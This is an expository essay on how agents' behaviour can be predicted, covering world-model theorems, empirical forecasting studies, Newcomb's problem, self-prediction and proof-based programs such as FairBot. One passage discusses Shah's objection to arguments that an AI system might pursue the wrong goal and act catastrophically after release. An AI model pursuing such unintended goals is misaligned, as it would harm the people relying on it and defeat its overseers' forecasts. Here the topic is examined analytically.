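A mouse that adapts well must have learned something about its world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines how much a system must have learned if it can cope with a wide range of changes without new training, given only a description of what has changed.

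One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. A simple version shows how her decisions reveal what she knows. Suppose 80 percent of patients normally have a certain infection. The doctor has to say whether a patient has it, and she wants to be right as often as possible. She learns that a treatment has cured each infected patient with probability m. The share still infected is 0.8 × (1 − m), so she answers "infected" when this is above one half, which is when m is below 0.375. A questioner who doesn't know how common the infection is can try different values of m, see her switch at 0.375, and calculate that the normal share is 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8.

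The questioner can repeat this after other changes, such as vaccinating every patient, to find out what affects the infection and how strongly. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all decision problems of this type, the best decisions under every such change reveal the entire causal graph behind the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. Slightly worse decisions reveal only an approximate graph, which may lack some weak links. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the loss from those decisions, as long as the loss is small. Conversely, anyone who has the causal graph can work out good decisions for all the changes.

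The theorem applies only to systems that cope with changes to every relevant variable, so it doesn't show that every agent has a complete causal model. The mouse, for example, can respond correctly to all four situations in the table if it knows only whether each probability is above or below one half. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment, such as a diagnosis. This excludes the mouse's decision, because its aim matters only by affecting where it lands. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to decisions that do affect the environment.

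*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. Suppose someone tells the mouse to aim right 100 times and lets it commit to one of two goals, landing on the right at most r times or more than r times. The second goal is easier when r is 60, and the first is easier when r is 90. A mouse that always picks the easier goal switches from the second to the first when r is about 75, so we can infer that it lands where it aims about 75 percent of the time.

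Their theorem covers any system that achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer who knows the system's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 if the system can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.065 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. Long plans require more accurate information because small errors add up. Rare events are an exception, since a system can do well without knowing their probabilities precisely.

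Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from a system that pursues only immediate results. Such a system needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The doctor also makes only one decision per patient, but her decisions reveal a great deal because she has to cope with changes to the ward. Adapting to changes in the world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. If the smell of coffee and a queue always appear together, someone can plan around them without knowing which causes the other. If the smell is then removed, that person needs to know which causes the other to predict the queue.

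In a test on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained systems failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the systems learned to handle longer goals.

Prediction by options infers an agent's policy from its beliefs and goals. Richens and colleagues start with the policy and goals and infer what the agent has learned about the world. They say they assume only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational. Competence is in one way a stronger assumption than the baker's assumption of rationality, because an owner who reasons perfectly from false beliefs can be rational and still fail. But they also describe a version in which the agent only has to do nearly as well as possible by its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that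 model, including its mistakes, which is what a predictor needs. But the baker would have to see how the café's owner pursued a long list of goals, and the owner has no reason to adopt those goals for her.

Both theorems assume that the system receives an explicit description of its task or of what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops this assumption, so the system's memory of what it has observed has to contain that information. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the system sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this restriction.

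The term "world model" can suggest more than the theorems prove. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", because researchers use it for things ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimated probabilities that an observer can recover from the policy. They don't claim that the system uses these probabilities to plan. A system that computes each move and a lookup table of stored moves would yield the same world model if they had the same policy.

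## Which method predicts better

The baker can ask which of her two methods gives better forecasts without deciding whether the café is an agent. But the method that does better on days like those in her record may do worse once wages change, and it may take more work than the forecast is worth. Researchers have compared the methods directly, mostly on people, but they rarely test accuracy in familiar conditions, accuracy under new incentives and the work required in the same study.

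### Simple games for small sums

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten laboratory data sets covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest, then repeated this with other divisions of the data.

Wright and Leyton-Brown could not score Nash equilibrium without modifying it, because in 82 percent of the games at least one person chose an action to which every equilibrium gave a probability of zero. They therefore added a fitted chance that a player chooses at random. Even so, equilibrium predicted worse than all the other models in eight of the ten datasets. They also tried using whichever equilibrium best fit the test data, which no real forecaster could do, and it still predicted significantly worse than the leading model in six of the ten.

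The leading model was quantal level-k, which combines the softmax rule with a small number of levels of reasoning. In the café example after wages rose, β is 0.2 per pound and a level-0 owner picks a price at random. A level-1 owner expects the baker to pick at random too, so full price is worth £45 to her and a discount £40, and she charges full price with probability 0.73. A level-2 owner expects a level-1 baker, so full price is worth about £52 to her and she charges it with probability 0.92. If a fifth of owners are at level 0, half at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the model forecasts full price with probability 0.74, whereas equilibrium gave the baker two opposite forecasts and no way to choose between them.

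Models with only softmax or only levels predicted less well overall than models with both. Each did better than the other on some datasets, which suggests that people both make more mistakes when a mistake makes little difference to their payoff and think only a few steps ahead.

However, the models that forecast best did not describe the players believably. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the fitted parameters in quantal level-k often made no sense as descriptions of how people reason, and that a simpler variant predicted better. For a related model, they estimated that people take between 0.51 and 0.59 steps of reasoning on average, compared with the well-known recommendation of 1.5.

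All these models predict agents by their options, so the study shows how much rationality to assume when using that method, which is considerably less than equilibrium requires. The study doesn't compare the models with a rule that leaves out goals.

### A network against the theories

In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that are fitted to data, with the best earlier model, which relied on features that experts had chosen by hand. The network's predictions were clearly better.

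The largest comparison so far is *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025). They generated 2,416 games with two options for each player and collected 93,460 choices. Each participant played 20 games, faced a new opponent each time, and saw no results until the end.

In one of the games, a player gets 17 or 30 points from row A, depending on whether the opponent chooses the first or second column, and 34 or 15 from row B. If the opponent is equally likely to choose either column, row A averages 23.5 points and row B 24.5. But the opponent never does worse by choosing the first column and sometimes does much better. A player who notices this should choose B, which gives 34 points instead of 17 when the opponent chooses the first column.

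Zhu and colleagues score each model by its "completeness". A model that always forecasts an even split scores 0, and a neural network that forecasts directly from the payoffs scores 100. The preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), also gives each model's squared error, including on 500 further games with new participants. The table converts these errors into the typical gap, in percentage points, between the forecast and actual share of people choosing a row.

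| Model | Completeness | Typical error | Typical error, 500 further games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an even split | 0 | 29.6 | – |
| Nash equilibrium | 22 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Softmax, one level of reasoning, dislike of risk | 82 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| The same with two levels and a separate guess about the opponent's noise | 86 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Softmax and levels, with a network adjusting them to each game | 97 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
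| Neural network alone | 100 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

By this measure, equilibrium does worse than forecasting an even split in every game, because it usually forecasts that everyone or no one will choose A. If 70 percent of people choose A, an even split is off by 20 points, a forecast that everyone will choose A is off by 30, and a forecast that no one will is off by 70. Equilibrium's 22 percent completeness is based on a different measure, R², which reflects whether forecasts tend to be higher in games where more people choose A.

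The network predicts nearly as well as any method could. About 39 people played each side of each game, so chance alone would typically move the observed share by up to 8 points from the true one.

When games resemble those it was fitted to, a fitted rule with no theory of the players predicts better than models that have one, though not by much once those models allow for mistakes. The 500 further games also resemble the training games, because the same procedure generated them, with whole-number payoffs between 1 and 50. The incentives change from game to game, but the network receives the payoffs as inputs and was trained on thousands of similar changes. The baker's record of one-day sales contained no such variation.

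The second-best model in the table combines both methods. It calculates the value of each option and applies the softmax rule, but a network sets β separately for each game. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the older models erred mainly because they used the same β for every game. People followed the values of their options closely in some games and loosely in others. They were more erratic when one player could win much more than the other, and less so when one equilibrium was the best result for both. They also took somewhat longer over games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

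### What the network has to work out

If a network predicts people's choices better than a method based on their options, it may have learned to evaluate those options itself, so its success doesn't show that they can be ignored. *ElementaryNet* (D'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible for GameNet, the network that Hartford and colleagues designed. It gives settings under which the part of GameNet meant to represent unthinking play finds the opponent's most tempting action, predicts that the opponent will take it, and applies a softmax rule to the player's own payoffs against that action.

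They then built a network that can't do this. It reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to one number, such as their sum, before doing anything more complicated. In the café's game, it might reduce an outcome to its £70 total, which hides who gets £40 and who gets £30. A player needs both figures to work out a best response, because it uses the opponent's payoffs to forecast the opponent's choice and its own payoffs to choose a reply. The network can combine several forecasts that use different numbers (the sum, the difference, either player's payoff), but each forecast can use only one of them.

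D'Eon and colleagues tested both networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies. Their restricted network predicted very badly on its own, worse than a two-parameter model that assumed random play at level 0 and added softmax responses to it. When they added a single level of softmax reasoning to the restricted network, it predicted as well as the best versions of GameNet.

The best forecasts in these games require calculating what each option is worth given what the other player will do. The researcher can write this calculation into the model or let a flexible network learn it. The network mostly adds a better description of the players who don't make the calculation. The contest between the two methods is therefore less clear-cut than it looks from the scores. GameNet counts as prediction by mechanism because nobody describes it in terms of goals, but part of what it learns may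 be the same arithmetic that the baker does when she predicts by options.

### When the choices on offer change

A harder test is to fit a model to one set of people and decisions and use it to predict the decisions in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), with 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated the "certainty equivalent" of various lotteries, the sure amount of money they considered as good as the lottery.

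One of the economic models was expected utility, with one adjustable number for how much people dislike risk. Another was cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. It replaces a probability p with

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ at 1 and γ at 0.6, a 1 percent chance counts as about 6 percent, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. Andrews and colleagues compared these models with two general-purpose algorithms that have no built-in assumptions about preferences. A random forest sorts past cases into small groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a new case from the average of its group. It repeats this with many different sortings and averages the predictions. Kernel regression also predicts from past cases, giving the most weight to those most similar to the new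 one.

Both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups when each method was fitted and tested on the same group. The margin was small. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility's was 1.21 times that of the random forest.

They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error on the second group by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to that group directly. In the best cases, the methods did about equally well, but in the worst 5 percent of transfers, this ratio was above 2.62 for prospect theory and above 6.42 for the random forest.

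The algorithms predicted the choices of new people about as well as prospect theory did, but they had trouble with new lotteries. To check whether the algorithms had learned the quirks of particular people, Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries, and the difference between the methods almost disappeared.

This may be because a random forest forecasts by averaging values from its training data. If the people in that data saw prizes of up to $50 and valued no lottery above $50, the forest can't forecast a value above $50 for an even chance of $500 or nothing. A model in which z dollars are worth z^0.8 to people gives that lottery a value of about $210. That estimate may be wrong, but it reflects the larger prize.

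This is the clearest evidence that describing people by what they want helps when their incentives change, and it fits Lucas's criticism of fitted economic equations. It tells us more about reliability than about typical accuracy, since the methods differ mainly in how badly they can fail. The main comparison fitted each method to only one group at a time and used the standard settings of two fairly simple algorithms. A model fitted to much broader data might do better.

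### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build such a model in *Centaur*. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model, which predicts how a text will continue. They then trained it on written records of 160 psychological experiments to predict what a participant would choose next. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that the resulting model, Centaur, matched human behaviour better than the original Llama and existing cognitive models did, including on some tasks absent from its training.

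A new task is a bigger step than a new game from the same generator, but an experiment that isn't among the 160 may still closely resemble one that is. A forecaster would want to know how accuracy falls as the resemblance decreases. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related criticism that nobody can interpret the performance of a model like this without carefully examining its training data.

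*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also attributes to Centaur's developers the idea that reproducing human behaviour is a sign that the model works like human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects that inference. It describes Llama's design as an unconstrained mapping from one sequence to another, which could equally well be trained to produce irrational behaviour. It also questions whether Centaur and the participants did the same task. In a go/no-go experiment, people press a button at some signals and hold back at others. Centaur had a written version of about 150,000 such trials by 463 people. To put people in the same position, an experimenter would have to give them 90 percent of that text to learn from and test them on the rest.

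These objections mostly concern explanation. A forecaster can use Centaur without believing that it resembles a mind. Because the model could have fitted irrational behaviour too, its success doesn't depend on the rationality assumption. But the question about training data affects forecasts too. If Centaur does well on a task because its training data included something very similar, its score there is little evidence of how well it would do after an unfamiliar change in incentives.

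Researchers have also used Centaur as a target for simpler models to match. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* describes revising a readable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with their network and arrived at softmax with a varying β.

### Cooking with a partner

In the studies so far, no one had to act on the forecast. In the computer game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and score points by making and serving soup. A bad forecast of one's partner leads to collisions and wasted ingredients. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) used a simplified version of the game to compare two ways of preparing an AI system to play with people.

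Some systems were trained with copies of themselves, which in effect taught them to expect a partner who plays well and in the same style. Others were trained with a simple model that imitates human play. The first group did very well with their own copies, but significantly worse than the second group when the partner was the model of human play. They also did worse with real people, though the difference was smaller.

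Carroll and colleagues also tested a program that plans its moves by predicting its partner's. A model of human behavior helped this planner only when it was the exact model its partner was running. A fitted rule that is only roughly right can be of little use for planning several steps ahead.

Much of the trouble comes from the choice of convention, which rationality can't settle. Two people who both want to serve soup quickly may still walk round a counter in opposite directions, and either direction is fine if both keep to it. The system trained with its copies used the wrong convention, although its goal was right. The two prices in the café's game present the same difficulty.

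Later researchers tried to fix this by training systems with a variety of skilled partners who follow different conventions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how this fails when the partner also has a different goal. In its example, a human player dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The system has trained only with partners who make onion soup, which earns the most points, so it keeps adding onions and they produce worthless mixed soup. The proposed remedy is to include training partners with other tastes, even tastes that lower the score. This method still predicts from goals but no longer assumes that everyone's goal is the official score.

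In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four systems in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only one system, CoMeDi, scored higher than an expert human partner, whose average was 3.25. This is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.045 and so few people took part. In 2,349 of 5,000 situations that CoMeDi met while playing with people, one convention had a probability above one half. In the others, the situation alone was not enough to identify the partner's convention.

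The 2019 experiment showed that assuming an ideal partner works badly. It compared that assumption with an imitation of people, but not with a model of a partner who has goals, makes mistakes and follows a convention, so it does not establish that learning from human data is superior, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its practical lesson may come from another finding, that the systems trained with the human model gained mostly by adapting to what their partner did.

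### What the models cost

Some of the option models in these studies have only one or two adjustable numbers. Zhu and colleagues' network needed 93,460 choices, for which they paid participants about $9,300 before bonuses. Centaur needed a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and data from 160 experiments, although its developers kept most of those numbers fixed and trained a much smaller set of added ones.

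D'Eon and colleagues used 16 years of processor time to compare 15 network designs. They trained each design in 12 configurations and repeated the whole procedure 250 times to make the comparisons precise, which comes to 45,000 networks at about three hours each. Someone who wanted a single forecaster would need to train only a few networks.

Option models can also require a lot of computation. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one dataset because each player in its games had between 200 and 800 actions. Fitting a model to it required repeatedly calculating expected values over as many as 640,000 outcomes per game.

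Outside the laboratory, the larger difficulty in predicting by options is finding out what the other agent wants, which behaviour alone can't settle without further assumptions. The difficulty doesn't arise in these studies because the experimenter printed every payoff on the screen, so the models were given what the baker has to find out about the café. The neural networks had the same advantage, since they used the same payoffs. Of the methods here, only a rule fitted just to past actions, like fictitious play, could work without the payoffs, and none of these studies shows how well it would have predicted without them.

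The baker will never have 93,460 observations of a single café. She can either write down a model from a few facts about costs or fit a rule to perhaps 20 price cuts. She could also borrow the softmax rule and a value of β from studies of other people, provided she corrects for the scale of the payoffs.

### Situations with no record

Some situations have never occurred, so there are no records of them to predict from. Rohin Shah, who worked with Carroll on Overcooked, raises this as an objection to basing arguments about the dangers of AI on the intentional stance. Those arguments usually claim that an AI system will do something new and catastrophic after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that people predict the system reliably when they treat it as having that goal, then all their successful predictions come from situations in which no catastrophe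 happened. Shah asks why the description should keep working in the new situation, where the catastrophe is supposed to happen.

He accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by an agent. But he argues that a forecast about new circumstances needs other support, such as details of how the system works, the kinds of system its training tends to produce, or trends in how earlier systems behaved.

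One reply is to count an intentional description as good only if it also predicts behaviour in new situations. To find such a description, a predictor would look for one that matches what causes the behaviour, which would require assumptions about the system's design and training. On this view, those assumptions explain why the description generalises, but the description still defines what an agent is.

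The reply may save the definition, but anyone who makes it has to accept Shah's point about forecasts. Even if "the café wants profit" is defined to also cover the days after wages rise, the baker can't tell from the definition whether the claim is true. She has to find out whether anyone reviews the software.

Shah's point counts equally against a rule fitted to past behaviour, and the lottery experiments suggest that such a rule can fail worse. Looking inside a system doesn't easily provide the missing support either, as Rajcic and Søgaard found with their classifiers.

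Past forecasts can provide some support if they cover the right kind of change. Andrews and colleagues calculate how large a model's error is likely to be in a new group, but their basic method assumes that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones. A new policy breaks this assumption, because the period after it differs from the period before. They point out that the method still works with data from before and after each of a collection of earlier changes. For AI systems, this would mean collecting cases in which people used a system's goals or mechanism to forecast its behavior in a new setting, then checked the forecast. These cases would be good evidence about further changes of the same kind and size, but much weaker evidence about a larger one.

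## What remains of options when the mechanism is known

Suppose the baker has tomorrow's wage bill and a current copy of the café's program, which calculates profits and posts whichever price earns more. She runs her copy and it prints "match", so she knows what the café will do.

Her forecast still involves comparing options, because the program compared them while it ran. It calculated that matching would earn £60 and holding £45. Although the café won't hold, she can use the £45 to work out that it will keep matching until something closes the £15 gap, which she couldn't tell from the word "match" alone.

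It is less clear what "holding would earn £45" means when the program and the figures rule out holding. The program's calculation doesn't depend on the answer, because its profit formula accepts either price regardless of which one the program will post. The question becomes difficult when someone reasons from facts that include the choice itself.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the problem, a woman faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. The day before, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

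| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One answer is to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever choice she makes, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, on average. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

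The other answer is to take both boxes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Causal decision theory supports this answer because it ranks options by what they would cause. Evidential decision theory ranks them by what choosing them would indicate, and usually supports taking one box.

Both arguments concern what the woman should do. The predictor doesn't have to decide which is right, because it only has to know what she will do. If it predicts by options, it needs to know which of the two theories she follows, in addition to the table and her love of money. Assuming that she is rational doesn't help, because philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. If it predicts by mechanism, it could scan her brain or ask what she said about the problem last year.

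The predictor doesn't need a view on whether she is free either. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) quotes a passage in which Kant says that if we knew a man's character and circumstances well enough, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still call him free. A predictor who agreed with Kant and one who thought freedom was an illusion could fill the boxes the same way.

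### Probabilities for one's own acts

The woman choosing between the boxes is in a different position from the predictor. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their options while still deciding between them. Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberator gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all.

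Spohn argued for the strong thesis in 1977, partly from how people bet. Suppose the café's owner is setting the price herself, and matching is worth £60 to her and holding is worth £45. Someone offers her a £10 ticket that pays £30 if she holds. She should buy it and hold, because the £20 gain raises the value of holding to £65, which is more than matching is worth. A £5 ticket that pays £15 has the same odds, but it would raise the value of holding only to £55, so she should refuse it and match. If the tickets were on tomorrow's weather, we could infer her probability of rain from the odds she accepted. When she bets on her own act, only the size of the gain matters, so we can't infer a probability from her bets.

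Rabinowicz agrees that the agent has no betting rate for her own act, but concludes only that bets are a poor measure here, because the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to act. Hájek (2016) gives a similar example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't influence the owner. She agrees on a price for a ticket that pays £10 if she matches, and only then learns whether she must buy or sell it. Since she has no idea which it will be, the deal gives her no reason to match or to hold. If her probability of matching is 0.95 and she judges the deal by its worse side, she will accept only a price of £9.50. He admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about which side they will be on.

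Spohn's other argument is simpler. The owner compares £60 with £45 without using the probability that she will match. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He adds that neither he nor Spohn considers them incoherent in themselves.

Levi's further argument also starts from a bet. If a ticket pays the owner £10 for matching, she can pay any price up to £10 without losing money, because she can match. If her probability equals the highest price she would pay per pound of prize, she must be certain that she will match. But Levi counts an option as available only if the chooser isn't certain that she won't take it. Holding is therefore no longer available, and the rule "choose the best option" no longer excludes anything, so Levi gives up the chooser's probabilities for her own choices to keep the rule useful.

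Hájek replies that the owner may doubt her own rationality. Even if she is sure she will choose the best option, she may not have worked out which one it is. He also denies that being certain she won't do something makes her unable to do it. A diner who is certain she will order red wine could still order white. These replies fit real café owners. They might fail only for an ideal reasoner who sees the best option at once, and Hájek points out that such a person has no need to deliberate.

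Probabilities for one's own acts may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that a deliberator can save time by giving less thought to options she is unlikely to choose. These probabilities also help explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man in Damascus believes that Death has predicted whether he will stay or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting for him in the predicted city. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is there, so he starts to lean towards Damascus, and then Death seems more likely to be in Damascus.

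Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees that these probabilities don't help to justify an act, but thinks they help to cause it. In his view, a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If the owner's growing confidence that she will decide to match leads her to match, the belief has produced its own evidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce uses this to answer the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's claim that people facing Newcomb's problem can't see themselves as choosing freely. He argues that such a person's belief about what she is about to do can outweigh all the earlier evidence about her.

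Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, consider the dispute between Joyce and Levi largely verbal. Joyce uses "belief" about one's decision for what the philosopher Frank Ramsey would have called an intention, and he also accepts that a deliberator may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Their view seems right about Joyce, but Hájek's disagreement with Levi is more than verbal. Hájek thinks that someone's past choices are evidence about what she will choose now, and that she can use it while she deliberates.

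Someone who predicts her own act may still have a decision to make. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and so predicts that he will walk. The paper argues that this prediction differs from a decision to walk, because a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely and a decision rests on reasons for acting.

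### Whether the thesis limits other people's forecasts

The baker can still assign probabilities to what the café will do. Levi applies his thesis only to acts that the deliberator now controls, so she can predict her own later choices as she would anyone else's. Hájek objects to arguments for the thesis from free will on similar grounds. If regarding a person as free ruled out probabilities for her choices, it would also rule out an onlooker's probabilities, which the thesis allows.

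The thesis does affect the baker's forecast if she is deciding on her own price and the café's price depends on hers. Suppose she thinks the café will discount with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she also gives an overall probability of 0.7 to a discount by the café, then anyone can calculate the probability she gives to her own discount:

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

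According to the strong thesis, she shouldn't assign the 0.7 while she is deciding. She doesn't need it to compare her prices, since the 0.9 and the 0.1 are enough. Hájek still counts it against the thesis that a person who expects her twin to choose as she does couldn't assign any probability to the twin's choice.

Levi uses similar arithmetic to deny that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. A chooser who knows how likely each forecast is, and how often each comes true, can calculate the probability of her own choice. His objection concerns only her reasoning, so the predictor can still forecast what she will do.

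### Telling the agent the forecast

A predictor with complete information can still fail if the agent sees the forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody could always predict an agent who is free to choose, even if the predictor has full information and the agent doesn't choose at random. If the baker puts her forecast in the window, and the café's program reads it and does the opposite, any forecast she displays will be wrong.

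A two-line program is enough to produce this limit, so it has little to do with freedom. The baker can avoid it by keeping her forecast private. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reach the same conclusion in *Embedded Agency*, that such a predictor must either be inaccurate or not share its prediction. They add that a predictor can control an agent that does whatever the predictor says it will do. If the café matches when the sign reads "match" and holds when it reads "hold", the baker can choose the café's price.

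### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that goes wrong by reasoning about itself. It can take $5 or $10, and its only goal is money. It has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount the program takes. Before acting, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

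If the program searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. To see why, let P be the statement "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. P is then true. The program took $5 and got $5, as P requires. It didn't take $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.
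3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can prove this from its own code.
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if a formal system of this kind can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. P therefore has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

P is true because the program acts on it, and further reasoning won't change that, so the program hasn't made a logical error. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious".

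They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the program takes the $10 only by default. A program that acts on the shortest proof about both options also takes the $10 in this simple world. But if its world is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that skips the complicated calculation.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The usual formula for the probability of a result given an act divides by the probability of the act, so it gives 0/0 if the program assigns probability zero to taking the $10. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses making the program uncertain about what it will do. The formula then gives a defined answer, but if the program would take the better option only after a cosmic ray hit its circuits, that answer is the probability of a result when the program is damaged, which may make the better option look worse.

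Another remedy is to make the program try each option at random now and then, so that it learns what the $10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a random act can have different consequences from a regular one. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read her source code. A single random theft might not count against her, but nobody would hire her if she normally stole.

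### The rejected option from outside

An outsider who runs the five-and-ten program for long enough sees it take the $5, and doesn't need to know what the $10 was worth. Someone who predicts its choice from its options, assuming it knows what each is worth, will wrongly expect it to take the $10. She could correct her prediction by assuming instead that the program believes the $10 would bring nothing, but she would have to study its code to discover that belief.

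The outsider can also see that taking the $10 would have paid $10. Demski and Garrabrant explain that whoever sets up such a problem has already divided it into an agent and a world with a gap where the agent goes. The outsider can put a different program in that gap and see how much money it would get. The experimenter described by Kenton and colleagues does much the same when she imposes a new rule on a decision.

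She would have the same difficulty as the program if she reasoned only from the two pieces of code as they are. Once she has proved that the program takes $5, she can also prove both "if it takes $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes $10, it gets a million". Even perfect knowledge of the mechanism doesn't tell her which of these to use to value the $10 option, so she has to consider a different mechanism.

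The five-and-ten problem has only one obvious replacement to make. Newcomb's problem has two if the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the chooser's program. Suppose the program takes one box and gets the million, and an outsider wants to know what it would have got by taking both. If she changes only the copy that picks up the boxes, the answer is $1,001,000. If she changes the predictor's copy too, the answer is $1,000. The dispute over whether to take one box or two is partly about which replacement to make, but the predictor can forecast the choice without making either.

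### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before it moves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that his "program equilibrium" is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different one. One solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and a player who submits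 anything else against a copy gets at most 1. But adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make both defect.

A program could simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid this regress with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

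Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection also seems consistent. Let Q be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If Q has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes Q true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so "if Q has a proof, then Q is true" is provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, Q is therefore provable in arithmetic too, and both FairBots cooperate.

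This is the same theorem that led the five-and-ten program to take the smaller sum. The results differ because each program does something different when it finds its proof. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for FairBots whose axioms differ to some extent.

If the proofs are reliable, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who replaces one of two FairBots with a program that defects therefore gets 1 point instead of 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives FairBot's equilibrium.

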